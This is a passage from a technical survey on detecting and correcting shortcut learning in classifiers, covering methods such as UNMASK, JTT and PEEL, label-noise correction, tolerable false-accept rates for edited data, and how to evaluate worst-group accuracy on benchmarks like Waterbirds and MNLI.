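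The confirmed rules, nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, included both shortcuts known from earlier work. Reducing the overlap between the two sentences to two words or fewer lowered BERT's probability for "entailment" by 15.0 points. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by 7.9 points. A person checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, and found that 94 kept the correct label.

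The rule with the strongest statistical association failed the test for both models. It applies when the premise has a word like "always" and the hypothesis has a word like "never", a combination that multiplies the odds of a contradiction by ten. Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as evidence that a model need not use a strong correlation. The data don't support this well, because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points, about as much as for some confirmed rules. The test had only 27 pairs of examples, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

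Like counting changed predictions, and for much the same reason, UNMASK could miss shortcuts that support the same prediction. When a classifier is very confident, even a large change in its score barely changes its probability. With two classes, halving a score of 10 lowers the probability from 99.995% to 99.3%, a drop of about 0.7 points, which is well below the 3-point threshold. By default, UNMASK removes all the suspected patterns in an example together, which reduces this risk but makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

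As a control, Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to film reviews. The statistical test selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and the edits confirmed none of the 13 rules they could test. This is the desired result, because such words express the sentiment the classifier is meant to detect. However, the test did not select genre words like "horror", which had misled the linear classifier in the experiment with edited reviews. The control therefore doesn't show whether UNMASK would catch a real shortcut in this kind of data.

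Ravuru and Srivastava used the rules as group labels rather than training on the edited examples, so that existing methods could balance the data without human annotation. For BERT trained on MNLI, the best of these methods raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

On CivilComments, retraining only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy across sixteen groups from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Earlier researchers reported a similar result, 70.1%, for the same method with hand-labelled groups. Although UNMASK had no demographic labels, its rules covered six of the eight identities in the dataset.

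To test whether the rules were worth the effort, Ravuru and Srivastava compared them with the ten single words that best predicted the label. With last-layer retraining, the single words reached 64.8%, or 68.2% after the same statistical filter. Another method trains the classifier alongside a model that sees only the suspected shortcuts. With that method, the unfiltered words did better than the rules, at 69.3% against 66.0%. The best way to find shortcuts may therefore depend on the method used to remove them.

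The causal test added little to the training results. For BERT, dropping the one rule that had failed a stricter version of the test raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The test is mainly useful for identifying what a particular model relies on. UNMASK makes only one pass, so it does not search for further shortcuts after retraining, when the model may have switched to another one.

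## Checking that new and upweighted examples have the right label

When a model's prediction differs from an example's label, either one may be wrong. Selecting examples where they differ therefore picks up mislabelled examples as well as counterexamples to the shortcut. Editing an example can also make a correct label wrong.

### Labelling errors in the error set

In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the first model in Just Train Twice (JTT) misclassified 40 of the 50 minority images and 20 of the 950 majority images. Upweighting these 60 images by a factor of 20 raised the minority share of the training weight to 38%.

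Suppose that another 30 majority images have the wrong label. The first model predicts their true class, which counts as a mistake because it doesn't match the label, so they join the error set. The total weight is now 90 × 20 + 910 = 2,710. The mislabeled images make up 3% of the data but get 30 × 20 = 600 of this weight, or 22%, while the minority images get only 30%.

As in adversarial data collection, a better model only increases the share of wrong labels among the apparent mistakes. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that loss functions designed to resist wrong labels don't help here either, because the model's predictions still differ from those labels.

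When people write examples to fool a model, other people check the labels, but JTT has no such step. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, added an automatic one. They take the first model's internal representation $x$ of each example and measure its *Mahalanobis distance* from the average $\mu_y$ of all examples with the same label $y$:

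$$M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu_y)^\top\Sigma_y^{-1}(x-\mu_y)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_y$ describes how the class varies, so a deviation counts more in directions where the class varies little. Misclassified examples that are too far from the average get no extra weight.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, on two datasets in which negation words are the shortcut.

| | FEVER, average | FEVER, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
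|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.8 | 48.6 | 84.9 | 72.0 |
| JTT | 86.8 | 50.5 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| JTT without outliers | 87.4 | 50.2 | 83.0 | 77.3 |

For each dataset, Chen and colleagues checked 100 outliers and 100 other examples by hand. On FEVER, 24 of the outliers had wrong labels, compared with 1 of the other examples. On MultiNLI, the counts were 10 and 4. One of these mislabeled examples pairs the premise that no promising treatments exist, according to Larry Gentilello, with the hypothesis that Gentilello asserted that effective treatments already exist, and is labeled "entailment".

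The method therefore finds labelling errors, but most of the outliers had the right label. This may explain why the worst group on FEVER didn't improve. That group consists of supported claims with a negation word, and most outliers were supported claims, so the filter may have removed useful counterexamples as well as errors. On MultiNLI, the filter removed almost nothing from the worst group.

### Correcting labels by a vote of similar examples

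Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before building the error set. They replace each example's label with the most common label among the $k$ examples with the most similar internal representations.

If 20% of labels are wrong at random and all 15 nearest neighbours belong to the right class, a majority vote is wrong only when at least 8 of the 15 have wrong labels, which has a probability of about 0.4%. With 30% wrong labels, the probability rises to 5%, so noisier data needs more neighbours.

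They tested the correction with two methods that retrain only the last layer. RAD upweights the mistakes of a deliberately simple first model. SELF, one of LaBonte and colleagues' methods, retrains on only the misclassified examples with the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after a given share of the retraining labels was flipped at random.

| Wrong labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
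|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| RAD after correction | 90.9 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| SELF after correction | 92.7 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 82.4 |

Without label correction, SELF does far worse than guessing. Mislabeled examples tend to have the highest loss, so SELF trains almost entirely on them and probably learns to give the opposite answer. On CelebA with 20% wrong labels, the correction raised RAD's worst-group accuracy from 0% to 82.3%.

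Another option is to select examples on which the first model is uncertain, whether or not it gets them right. END, a method of this kind, reached 82% to 84% on Waterbirds at every noise level. It therefore handles wrong labels well, but it does worse than RAD and SELF when the labels are clean.

The correction could also replace the right label of a counterexample with a wrong one. If a network relies on the background, its features for a waterbird on land may be close to those of landbirds, whose labels would then outvote the right one. This hardly happened on Waterbirds, since the results with clean labels stayed almost the same. But the images used for retraining came from the validation set, in which half of each class is on each background. In a biased training set, a waterbird on land would have far fewer other waterbirds on land among its neighbours.

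The test was also favourable because the internal representations came from a network trained on clean labels and the errors were random. Real labelling errors are more likely on images that are hard to recognise, and similar images may share the same error, in which case a vote would confirm the wrong label.

### How many false accepts are tolerable

The main concern with edited examples is the false accept, in which the validator passes an edit that changed the core feature but kept the old label. Suppose an editor moves a gull from the sea to a forest and accidentally turns it into a sparrow. If the validator accepts the image as a waterbird, the model learns to rely less on the bird itself. In the experiments with edited squares, the random teacher accepted many such edits and reduced the classifier to guessing.

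Alavi derives how many false accepts a model can tolerate. The linear model from the previous section classifies every group correctly if the core feature's salience, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, exceeds the total salience $R$ of the uncovered shortcuts. Here $p$ is the probability that the core feature agrees with the label. Let $\delta$ be the share of false accepts among the accepted edits. If they occur independently of the label and the shortcuts, and every training input is an edited copy, the core feature agrees with the label with probability

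$$p_\delta=p(1-\delta)+(1-p)\,\delta.$$

The uncovered shortcuts stay as predictive as before, because the edit left them alone. If the gull picture had a watermark that usually accompanies waterbirds, the sparrow picture still has it, and it still matches the label. The core feature remains stronger than the uncovered shortcuts as long as $\delta$ is below

$$\delta^*=\frac{p-\sigma(R)}{2p-1},\qquad \sigma(R)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-R}}.$$

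With a single uncovered shortcut, $\sigma(R)$ is the probability that this shortcut agrees with the label. If the core feature is right 95% of the time and the shortcut 90%, the limit is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.90, or about 5.6%. At that rate, the core feature agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, no more often than the shortcut does.

If there are no uncovered shortcuts, $\sigma(R)=0.5$ and the limit is 50%. Only the core feature then predicts the label, so with unlimited data even a weak link between them is enough. If a second uncovered shortcut is right 70% of the time, the two shortcuts together outweigh the core feature (odds of 21 to 1 versus 19 to 1), and the model fails on the worst group even if the validator makes no mistakes.

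Class imbalance lowers the limit because the model starts out favouring the more common class. If a share $\pi$ of the examples belongs to the rarer class, $R$ in the formula becomes $R+\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$. The table gives the limit for a core feature that is right 95% of the time.

| Uncovered shortcuts | Equal classes | Rarer class 21% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18% |
| One, right 90% of the time | 5.6% | none tolerable |
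| Two, right 90% and 70% of the time | none tolerable | none tolerable |

In simulations of the linear model, the limit was accurate to within about one percentage point. The limit was much lower when only half of the training inputs were edited copies. In one setting it fell from 24% to 6%, because the covered shortcuts still predicted the label in the unedited half.

The share of accepted edits that are damaged depends on the editor as well as the validator. Suppose the validator catches 80% of damaged images and passes 90% of good ones. If the editor damages 20% of the images, damaged images make up 0.04/(0.04 + 0.72), or 5.3%, of the accepted edits. If it damages 40%, they make up 13%.

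### Why fitting the data exactly is riskier

The formula assumes that the features sometimes don't match the label, so the model has to weigh them against each other. If the core feature and the uncovered shortcuts match the label in all the real training data, a single false accept can make the model ignore the core feature.

The sparrow with the waterbird watermark and the label "waterbird" is a false accept. Training has taught the model to ignore the background, so it can use only the landbird and the waterbird watermark to classify the image. A real landbird with the same misleading watermark has the same features, so a model that fits the false accept must misclassify the real landbird.

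Alavi simulated this with one false accept among 1,000 training examples. Worst-group accuracy fell to zero after 873 training steps, when the model first fitted that example. A penalty on large weights helped because it let the model leave a few examples misclassified. The model tolerated up to 5 false accepts with a moderate penalty and up to 30 with a penalty ten times as strong. Adding even one real counterexample to the uncovered shortcut also restores some weight to the core feature.

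### Adding false accepts on purpose

To test the theory on deep networks, Alavi took a chosen share of the edited training images, replaced the bird or animal with one of the other class, and kept the old label. The photographs were the Waterbirds images with a watermark as a second shortcut, and the small images were the cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

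| False accepts | Birds, only background covered | Birds, both shortcuts covered | Cats and dogs, all four covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4 | 98.2 | 73.3 |
| 5% | 63.4 | 96.8 | 69.3 |
| 10% | 45.7 | 85.9 | 63.7 |
| 20% | 16.5 | 78.9 | 61.3 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 78.9 | 54.7 |

When only the background was covered, 5% false accepts lowered accuracy by 30 points. In images where the bird contradicted both the background and the watermark, the network's answer matched the bird 90% of the time without false accepts and 18% with them. When both shortcuts were covered, 5% false accepts did little harm. In the last two rows, the network answered "landbird" every time, which gives 78.9% accuracy because 78.9% of the birds in each test group are landbirds.

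Alavi set the expected limits in advance, at 10% with the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. Both were too high because they assumed equal classes. The corrected limits are about 3% and 21%, which fit the results better, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure. The smallest share tested was 5%, so the experiment can't show whether 3% is right.

In the cats-and-dogs experiment, where the network was trained from scratch, accuracy declined gradually as the share of false accepts grew, with no sharp threshold. The decline was probably smoother than in the linear model because real images vary in how easy the animal is to recognise, whereas in the linear model all the images in a group with an intact core feature cross the decision boundary together. Editing only half of the training images again made the network less tolerant of false accepts. With 10%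 false accepts among the edits, worst-group accuracy was 21.0% when half of the images were edited and 63.7% when all of them were.

The prediction about exact fitting was only partly right. With the background covered and 5% false accepts, a network trained for longer and without a penalty on large weights reached 47.2%, compared with 63.4% for the regular network. With both shortcuts covered, it reached 97.8%, slightly better than the regular network.

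PEEL's consistency penalty mattered more there. PEEL normally applies it when the network gives different answers to an image and its edited copy. For a false accept, the penalty directly trains the network to ignore the change of bird. With both shortcuts covered and 10% false accepts, removing the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 85.9% to 96.9%.

### Automatic validators

Automatic validators can have false accept rates much higher than 5% or 10%. Alavi tried an image editor that follows written instructions and had a vision-language model check that the main object was unchanged. The editor had visibly altered the bird or car in 39% to 81% of the accepted edits, depending on the dataset. Some of the redrawn birds may still have been of the right kind, so these figures are upper limits on the false accept rate. With the same validator, the share fell to zero when the editor could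 repaint only the area around the object.

Edits are even harder to validate when they come from a network trained to change the classifier's output. Alavi experimented with such a network and used CLIP as the validator. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the cat or dog and 92% of those that altered the bird. On cat and dog images, the network had learned to cover most of the image with stripes and other patterns. CLIP had to choose between "cat" and "dog", and gave the original class a probability of 53% to 60%, just above the 50% threshold. Adding a "neither" option and raising the threshold to 80% reduced the number of bad edits, but CLIP still accepted more than half of those that remained.

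Ranking edits by their effect on the model has a similar weakness, because changing the core feature often has the largest effect. When Alavi deliberately added a bird swap to PEEL's list of candidate edits, it changed the score by about 9, compared with 3 for the background and 1.5 for the watermark. Without a check on labels, PEEL would have ranked the bird as the most important shortcut.

### Auditing a sample by hand

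Checking every edit by hand is often too expensive, but a sample can show whether a type of edit is safe to use:

1. Sort the accepted edits by type, such as background replacement or watermark removal, and draw a random sample from each. Pooling the types could hide a bad one.
2. Have someone label each sampled image without seeing the label it would carry in training.
3. Count the disagreements and compute an upper confidence bound on the type's false accept rate.
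4. Discard types whose bound exceeds a limit set in advance.

The 95% bound is the highest error rate at which a sample with so few wrong labels would still turn up 5% of the time. If all $m$ labels in the sample are right, it solves $(1-\delta)^m=0.05$, so

$$\bar\delta=1-0.05^{1/m}.$$

If a sample of 50 edits contains no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 5.8%. The bound rises to 14.8% with three errors and 17.4% with four. Alavi used samples of 50 and a limit of 15%, so a type of edit could pass with up to three errors.

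That limit is too generous for many cases. In the example with one uncovered shortcut, the highest tolerable error rate is only 5.6%, and even 50 edits without an error don't show that the rate is below that. Showing that it is below 3% takes 99 edits without an error, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. If the editor makes occasional mistakes, the sample should be larger still, because at a true error rate of 1%, a sample of 99 would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

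Ravuru and Srivastava manually checked 100 edited texts and found 6 wrong labels, which gives an upper bound of 11.5% on the error rate. Each such bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so testing many types requires a stricter calculation. For ten types, one can allow each bound a 0.5% chance instead, which raises the bound for 50 edits without an error from 5.8% to 10.1%.

In Alavi's tests, the audit removed the bird swap every time. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6% on the birds, and from 71.3% to 60.8% in the same test on cats and dogs. This was an easy case because every accepted swap had the wrong label. A type of edit with errors in only 10% of cases would be much harder to catch. Alavi had no human checkers and relied on the known contents of the images or, where these were unavailable, on a second model. A second model can miss the same errors as the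 validator, which is a good reason to use people for this step.

If a type of edit is discarded, the data no longer covers the shortcut it addressed, and fewer false accepts among the remaining edits are enough to harm the model. It may be better to repair the editor first, for instance by preventing it from changing the object, and then audit a fresh sample.

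## Testing whether the selection rule caused the improvement

Worst-group accuracy may rise after a round because the selection rule found the right examples, or because the model trained for longer, on more data, or with more balanced classes. Controlled comparisons can separate these explanations, but they can't show which feature is the shortcut, because the training data alone do not contain that information.

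### Why the data cannot identify the shortcut

Alavi traces this limit to *ZIN*, a 2022 paper by Lin and colleagues, and proves it for a dataset with two features, A and B. Each feature is positive or negative and usually matches the label. One theory is that A is the core feature and B the shortcut, and another is that it's the other way round. Both theories fit the training data equally well. They disagree about what the right label is when the features point in different directions:

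| Feature A | Feature B | Right label if A is the core feature | Right label if B is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | positive | negative |
| negative | positive | negative | positive |

A classifier gives each input a single answer, which is right under one theory and wrong under the other. Its accuracies under the two theories therefore add up to 100%. If it gets 90% of these inputs right when A is the core feature, it gets 10% right when B is.

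Counterexamples in the training data don't solve the problem. If feature A matches the label in 95% of the examples and feature B in 90%, A is more reliable in this dataset, but it could still be a shortcut because core features can be noisy.

In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 275 real chest X-rays, chosen so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from the front and every healthy person from the back. The network reached 97.9% accuracy on validation images chosen in the same way, but only 39.6% on 53 test images that broke the pattern. If the task had been to recognise the direction of the X-ray, the same answers on those 53 images would have scored 60.4%. The training and validation images do not show which task was intended.

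### What each kind of rule assumes

Since the data can't identify the shortcut, every selection rule relies on an outside assumption, and each of the common ones is sometimes false.

Methods that collect a model's mistakes, such as Just Train Twice (JTT), assume that errors concentrate in minority groups. When Alavi collected difficult landbirds from the Waterbirds validation set, 93% of them had a water background, but this can look like stronger evidence than it is because half of all landbirds in that set have one. In the watermarked version, where the validation set had the same correlations as the training set, only 13% of the difficult landbirds had a mismatched background, compared with about 5% of all images. The assumption fails completely on the many-to-many version of Spawrious because the available images include none of the combinations that appear at test time.

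Learning from Failure assumes that networks learn shortcuts first. So do two other methods that Alavi tested. SPARE clusters the network's early outputs within each class and samples small clusters more often. EIIL uses a model from the first training pass to infer two groups, then applies group DRO to them. With Alavi's usual training settings, the early outputs did not separate the minority groups. Worst-group accuracy was 76.4% for SPARE and 76.8% for EIIL on Waterbirds, compared with 74.1% for standard training, and neither method helped noticeably on CelebA. With its published training settings, SPARE did much worse on CelebA, at 20.6%. (Alavi had to reimplement SPARE because its code isn't public, which may have affected the results.)

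Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation assumes that the core feature is the most informative one. This is false for Alavi's images of cats and dogs, where each of the four artificial shortcuts predicts the label better than the animal does.

On the same dataset, a selection rule could make three correct choices and still seem not to work. When Alavi covered one, two or three of the four shortcuts, worst-group accuracy averaged 0.1%, 0.7% and 6.3%, respectively. With all four covered, it was 70.9%.

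Methods that edit examples depend on the validator recognizing the core feature. But CLIP, which Alavi used as a validator in some experiments, itself relies on backgrounds. Alavi had it classify the watermarked birds without further training, by comparing each image with a text description of each class. Worst-group accuracy was 73.6% when the descriptions named species, 46.3% when they gave only the class names, and 32.8% when they included habitats. A validator like this could reject a good picture of a gull because the background is a forest.

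Group labels involve an assumption too, because someone has to decide that the background is irrelevant and the bird isn't.

### Scores that partly measure the shortcut

Many selection rules rank examples by a score, such as the loss or the model's confidence. The score is supposed to measure how difficult or informative an example is. If the model relies on a shortcut, the score also depends on whether the shortcut matches the label.

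On CelebA, this second effect can dominate. About half of the non-blond people are men, but men made up 82% of those Alavi's network classified most confidently and only 8% of the difficult ones. Using these scores to separate typical from unusual photographs would therefore mostly separate men from women.

This helps JTT but harms methods that delete difficult examples as noise. Mulchandani and Kim avoided the problem in their experiment with lines drawn on images by measuring difficulty before they added the lines. Real data usually has no version without the shortcut on which to measure difficulty.

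The score also can't show that the selection worked. Examples selected for their high loss will have a high loss whether they are counterexamples, mislabeled images or blurry photographs. To tell these apart, someone has to inspect a sample or measure how the selected examples affect the final model.

### Comparisons that isolate the rule

Four comparisons help to find out why a selection worked.

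| Compare the selected examples with | Keep the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | Number of examples and training steps | Does the rule do better than extra data? |
| A matched set without the shortcut | Images and labels | Does breaking the correlation matter? |
| A selection based on true group labels | Training method | How much could a better rule gain? |
| Other examples from the same groups | Number from each group | Does it matter which examples the rule picks within a group? |

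On Waterbirds, a random selection of 50 training images would contain only two or three counterexamples, so even a mediocre rule should beat random selection. But a rule could do so just by balancing the classes, as JTT mostly did on CivilComments. A stricter random control would take the same number of examples from each class as the rule did.

The third comparison often changes more than one thing at once. Liu and colleagues compare JTT with group DRO, which uses true group labels but also trains differently, so the gap between them could come from better groups or from a better way of using them. A cleaner test would put the true minority groups into JTT's error set and leave the rest unchanged.

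All methods in a comparison also need the same information for tuning. Liu and colleagues tested three methods that don't use group labels in training. They chose each method's settings once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. Only the second requires group labels. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
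|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When JTT was tuned without group labels, it did worse on both datasets than standard training tuned with them, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. If a comparison used group labels to tune only JTT, part of JTT's gain would therefore come from the tuning rather than from its selection rule. Tuning JTT doesn't take many of these labels, though. It still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), and 76.0% with a twentieth.

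### Changing JTT's error set

Liu and colleagues also tested the selection itself by changing the error set on Waterbirds in two ways.

In the first test, they removed all waterbirds on water from the error set. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, even though removing these majority-group examples might seem like an improvement.

The group sizes suggest why. The table shows what share of each background's training weight comes from waterbird images. It uses the error set estimated in the section on reweighting and assumes that the upweight factor stays at 100.

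| | Waterbirds among water images | Waterbirds among land images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upweighting | 85% | 1.6% | 72.6% |
| Full error set | 67% | 56% | 86.7% |
| Without the waterbirds on water | 13% | 56% | 80.7% |

Without the waterbirds on water, the upweighted landbirds dominate the images with a water background. The correlation reverses, so water now predicts a landbird. Upweighting a perfect list of all 240 counterexamples by this factor would cause the same problem, because waterbirds would make up only 5% of the water images. More accurate selection can therefore make the result worse unless the weights change too, so a test with true group labels needs its own upweight factor.

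In the second test, Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group. Worst-group accuracy was almost unchanged, at 86%. They conclude that the number of images from each group matters, but not which images they are.

This conclusion is well supported for the larger groups. For waterbirds on land, the result could hardly have been different, because the error set already contained about 49 of the group's 56 training images, and any random draw of 49 distinct images would include at least 42 of the same ones. The result also comes from one dataset, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs. However, it is consistent with how JTT works on CivilComments.

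If the result holds more generally, better rules would be easier to find, because a rule would only have to estimate the group proportions well, not find especially informative images. Mulchandani and Kim's results suggest that it doesn't always hold. In their experiments, the hardest images with a shortcut did nearly all the harm, so it mattered a lot which members of a group they deleted.

### Counterexamples and matched images

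Zhang and colleagues ran a clean test of whether counterexamples help more than ordinary data. They first trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes. In a second training phase, they added a small bright patch to the lower right corner of every training image of a car. The network came to rely on the patch, and its accuracy on cars without it fell to 48.3%.

To measure reliance on the patch, they added it to 9,000 test images of other things and calculated the share of predictions that changed, which they call the *shortcut sensitivity*. It rose from 0.012 before the second phase to 0.335 after it.

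They then continued training with a few additional images, chosen in one of three ways:

- **Counterexamples.** About half the images showed other objects with the patch, under their true labels. The rest showed cars without the patch.
- **Matched images.** These were exactly the same images with the same labels, but none had the patch.
- **Random images.** These had no patch either, and came from all classes.

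All three kinds of training also included 5,000 other images per pass, so that the network wouldn't forget what it had learned. The table shows how much each kind reduced the network's sensitivity to the shortcut.

| Additional images | Counterexamples | Matched images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

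With 50 images, the counterexamples reduced sensitivity from 0.335 to about 0.10, and accuracy on cars rose to 80.5%. The matched images reduced sensitivity only to about 0.25. Since the two sets differ only in the patch on about 25 images, the patch must account for the larger reduction.

More than a third of the 0.234 reduction also occurred with the matched set, so the counterexamples can't be credited with all of it. That part probably came from continued training on ordinary images, and it didn't grow when the matched set increased from 10 to 200 images. Adding more counterexamples did help, although with diminishing returns.

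The advantage of the counterexamples appeared in all five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.120 to 0.177. The reported $p$-value of 0.031 is the lowest that this test can give with five runs. Zhang and colleagues also gave the same additional training to networks that had never learned the shortcut. Overall accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point.

The experiment shows that counterexamples work, but it doesn't test a rule for finding them, because Zhang and colleagues created the shortcut themselves and could add it to any image. They state this limit and don't claim to have a method for discovering unknown errors.

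A second experiment by the same group shows a case where random selection did not help. A program searching a five-dimensional space for the best location settled on a broad, fairly good region and missed a narrower, better one. In 19 runs with this error, up to ten additional measurements at random locations never corrected it. A single measurement near the better region corrected it in 13 runs, and five measurements corrected it in all 19. Random points rarely land in a small region, just as random images rarely come from a small minority group. However, the researchers again knew where to look when they chose the targeted measurements.

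### Random edits with the same budget

PEEL has a rule for choosing what to edit, and Alavi compared it with random edits on the watermarked version of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with standard training, 76.3% with random edits and 98.2% with PEEL. Because PEEL found both shortcuts, naming them in advance would have produced the same final models.

Better selection explains only part of the 22-point gap between PEEL and random edits. With random edits, each image received one of six edits: a new background, a change to the watermark, a swap of the bird, or one of three irrelevant edits such as mirroring. The simulated validator accepted a tenth of the proposed bird swaps. With PEEL, the background and watermark both varied at random in every image.

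Each shortcut therefore varied in only about 20% of the images in the random condition. The background still matched the bird in about 86% of images and the watermark matched it in about 82%, compared with 50% for both under PEEL. Part of the gap comes from how often the shortcuts varied rather than from which edits the rule chose.

A fairer control would pick two kinds of edit at random and apply both to every image. Alavi didn't run this, but other results allow a rough estimate. Covering only the background gave 93.4% and covering only the watermark gave 85.8%. If we exclude the bird swap and assume the three irrelevant edits have no effect, the average over all ten possible pairs is about 84%. By this estimate, choosing the right edits adds about 15 points instead of 22.

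The random condition also had no audit, and bird swaps gave about 1.7% of its edited images a wrong label. This may have done more damage than worst-group accuracy shows. Alavi tested the networks on images in which the bird contradicted both the background and the watermark. The network's answer matched the bird in 58.8% of these images after standard training, 45.8% after random edits and 97.0% after PEEL. Random edits improved worst-group accuracy but made the network less likely to classify these images by the bird.

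On CelebA, generated edits lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0% in a run where Alavi retrained only the last layer on a subset of the images. A control run that did the same without edits reached 43.5%, so the edits caused most of the drop.

### When using every edit works as well as selecting

In natural language inference, selection didn't help. Alavi trained BERT on MNLI and used a language model to rewrite the training pairs in 12 ways. The rewrites changed word overlap, negation, length, names, style and other features while keeping the label. Alavi then tested several methods of choosing among the 12 types of rewrite against using all of them equally. The table gives accuracy on HANS.

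| | Additional training steps | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 59.0% |
| All 12 types | 4,000 | 59.4% |
| All 12 types | 12,000 | 63.3% |
| Types selected by PEEL | 4,000 | 57.2% |
| Types selected by PEEL | 12,000 | 62.4% |
| Types selected by a learned adversary | 10,000–12,000 | 62.3% |
| All 12 types, no consistency penalty | 12,000 | 64.7% |
| Types selected by MD-PEEL, no consistency penalty | 12,000 | 62.8% |

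With equal training, using every type did at least as well as any selection. The difference between 64.7% and 62.8% counts as a tie under the rule Alavi had set in advance ($p=0.15$). Two further runs of each method made the difference slightly larger and statistically significant ($p=0.04$), but Alavi added those runs afterwards.

The number of training steps mattered more than the selection. Tripling the steps added about four to five points, whether or not PEEL chose the types. The learned adversary, at 62.3%, beats the version that used all 12 types for 4,000 steps by about three points, but this unequal comparison could easily have been mistaken for a benefit of selection. None of the runs continued standard training for 12,000 steps without rewrites, so extra training may also explain part of the improvement over standard training.

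Selection failed partly because MD-PEEL never proposed word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests. Overlap is a relation between two sentences, so it is not visible in either one alone. Nearly all the hypotheses MD-PEEL confirmed were about style or complexity, such as "Complex or indirect phrasing".

A better selection rule would have had few useful rewrites to select anyway. To counter the shortcut, the training data needs pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were such pairs.

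Alavi also tried a method that uses hand-written measures of the HANS shortcuts to train BERT to rely on other evidence. It reached 69.8% on HANS, so knowing the shortcuts in advance helped more here than any of the automatic selection rules. Its accuracy on MNLI was 1.3 points lower than with standard training.

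## Measuring progress between rounds and deciding when to stop

After each round, someone has to judge whether the model relies less on the shortcut and whether another round is worthwhile. A validation set split from the training data isn't enough to decide this, because it contains the same shortcut.

In an extreme example, Delzer and Bender trained a network to detect cancer in 800 tissue images from Camelyon17, where the hospital matched the label in 98% of cases. The network's accuracy was 99.0% on 200 validation images with the same correlation, but on a test set with equally sized groups it was 55.3% overall and 9.2% in the worst group. Anyone choosing models by validation accuracy would have preferred this network to a corrected one that scored 98%.

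Group labels would not have helped much here, because each minority group had only two validation images. Both of the network's validation errors were in the same minority group, so its accuracy on the other appeared to be 100%. Its test accuracy on that group was about 12%, assuming it classified the majority groups almost perfectly.

### What each measure shows

In this invented example, a round of augmentation lowers average accuracy on 1,000 test images but doubles worst-group accuracy.

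| | Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 450 | 98% | 92% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 60% | 84% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 40% | 80% |
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 98% | 92% |
| **Average accuracy** | | 93.2% | 91.0% |
| **Average group accuracy** | | 74% | 87% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 40% | 80% |

The new model gets 54 fewer answers right in the majority groups and 32 more right in the minority groups. Average group accuracy is the expected accuracy if all groups were equally common in use. With these numbers, the new model is better overall when the minority groups make up more than about 16% of inputs.

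Average group accuracy can rise while worst-group accuracy falls. When Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer of a network that recognises blond hair, the average rose from 72.7% to 73.1%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. Tracking worst-group accuracy would reveal this, but it is often measured on a small number of images.

Sensitivity to edits measures reliance on a shortcut more directly. It is the share of predictions that change when someone edits only the shortcut. Measuring it requires a reliable way to make those edits but no group labels. Alavi measured it on Waterbirds by swapping backgrounds.

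| | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions changed by the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 12.9% |
| ShortcutProbe | 85.6% | 5.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 9.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| PEEL | 94.0% | 1.5% |

Just Train Twice (JTT) raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points but left sensitivity to the background almost unchanged. Its accuracy rose for waterbirds on land and fell for landbirds on water, so the network may be predicting "waterbird" more often while still relying on the background about as much as before.

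Low sensitivity isn't enough either, since a model that always answers "landbird" has a sensitivity of zero. The measure also favours PEEL, because PEEL trains on the same kind of edit that the measure uses.

### Group labels for choosing the settings

Most methods in this literature use worst-group accuracy on a validation set to choose their settings and the number of training passes. JTT lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it by average accuracy instead.

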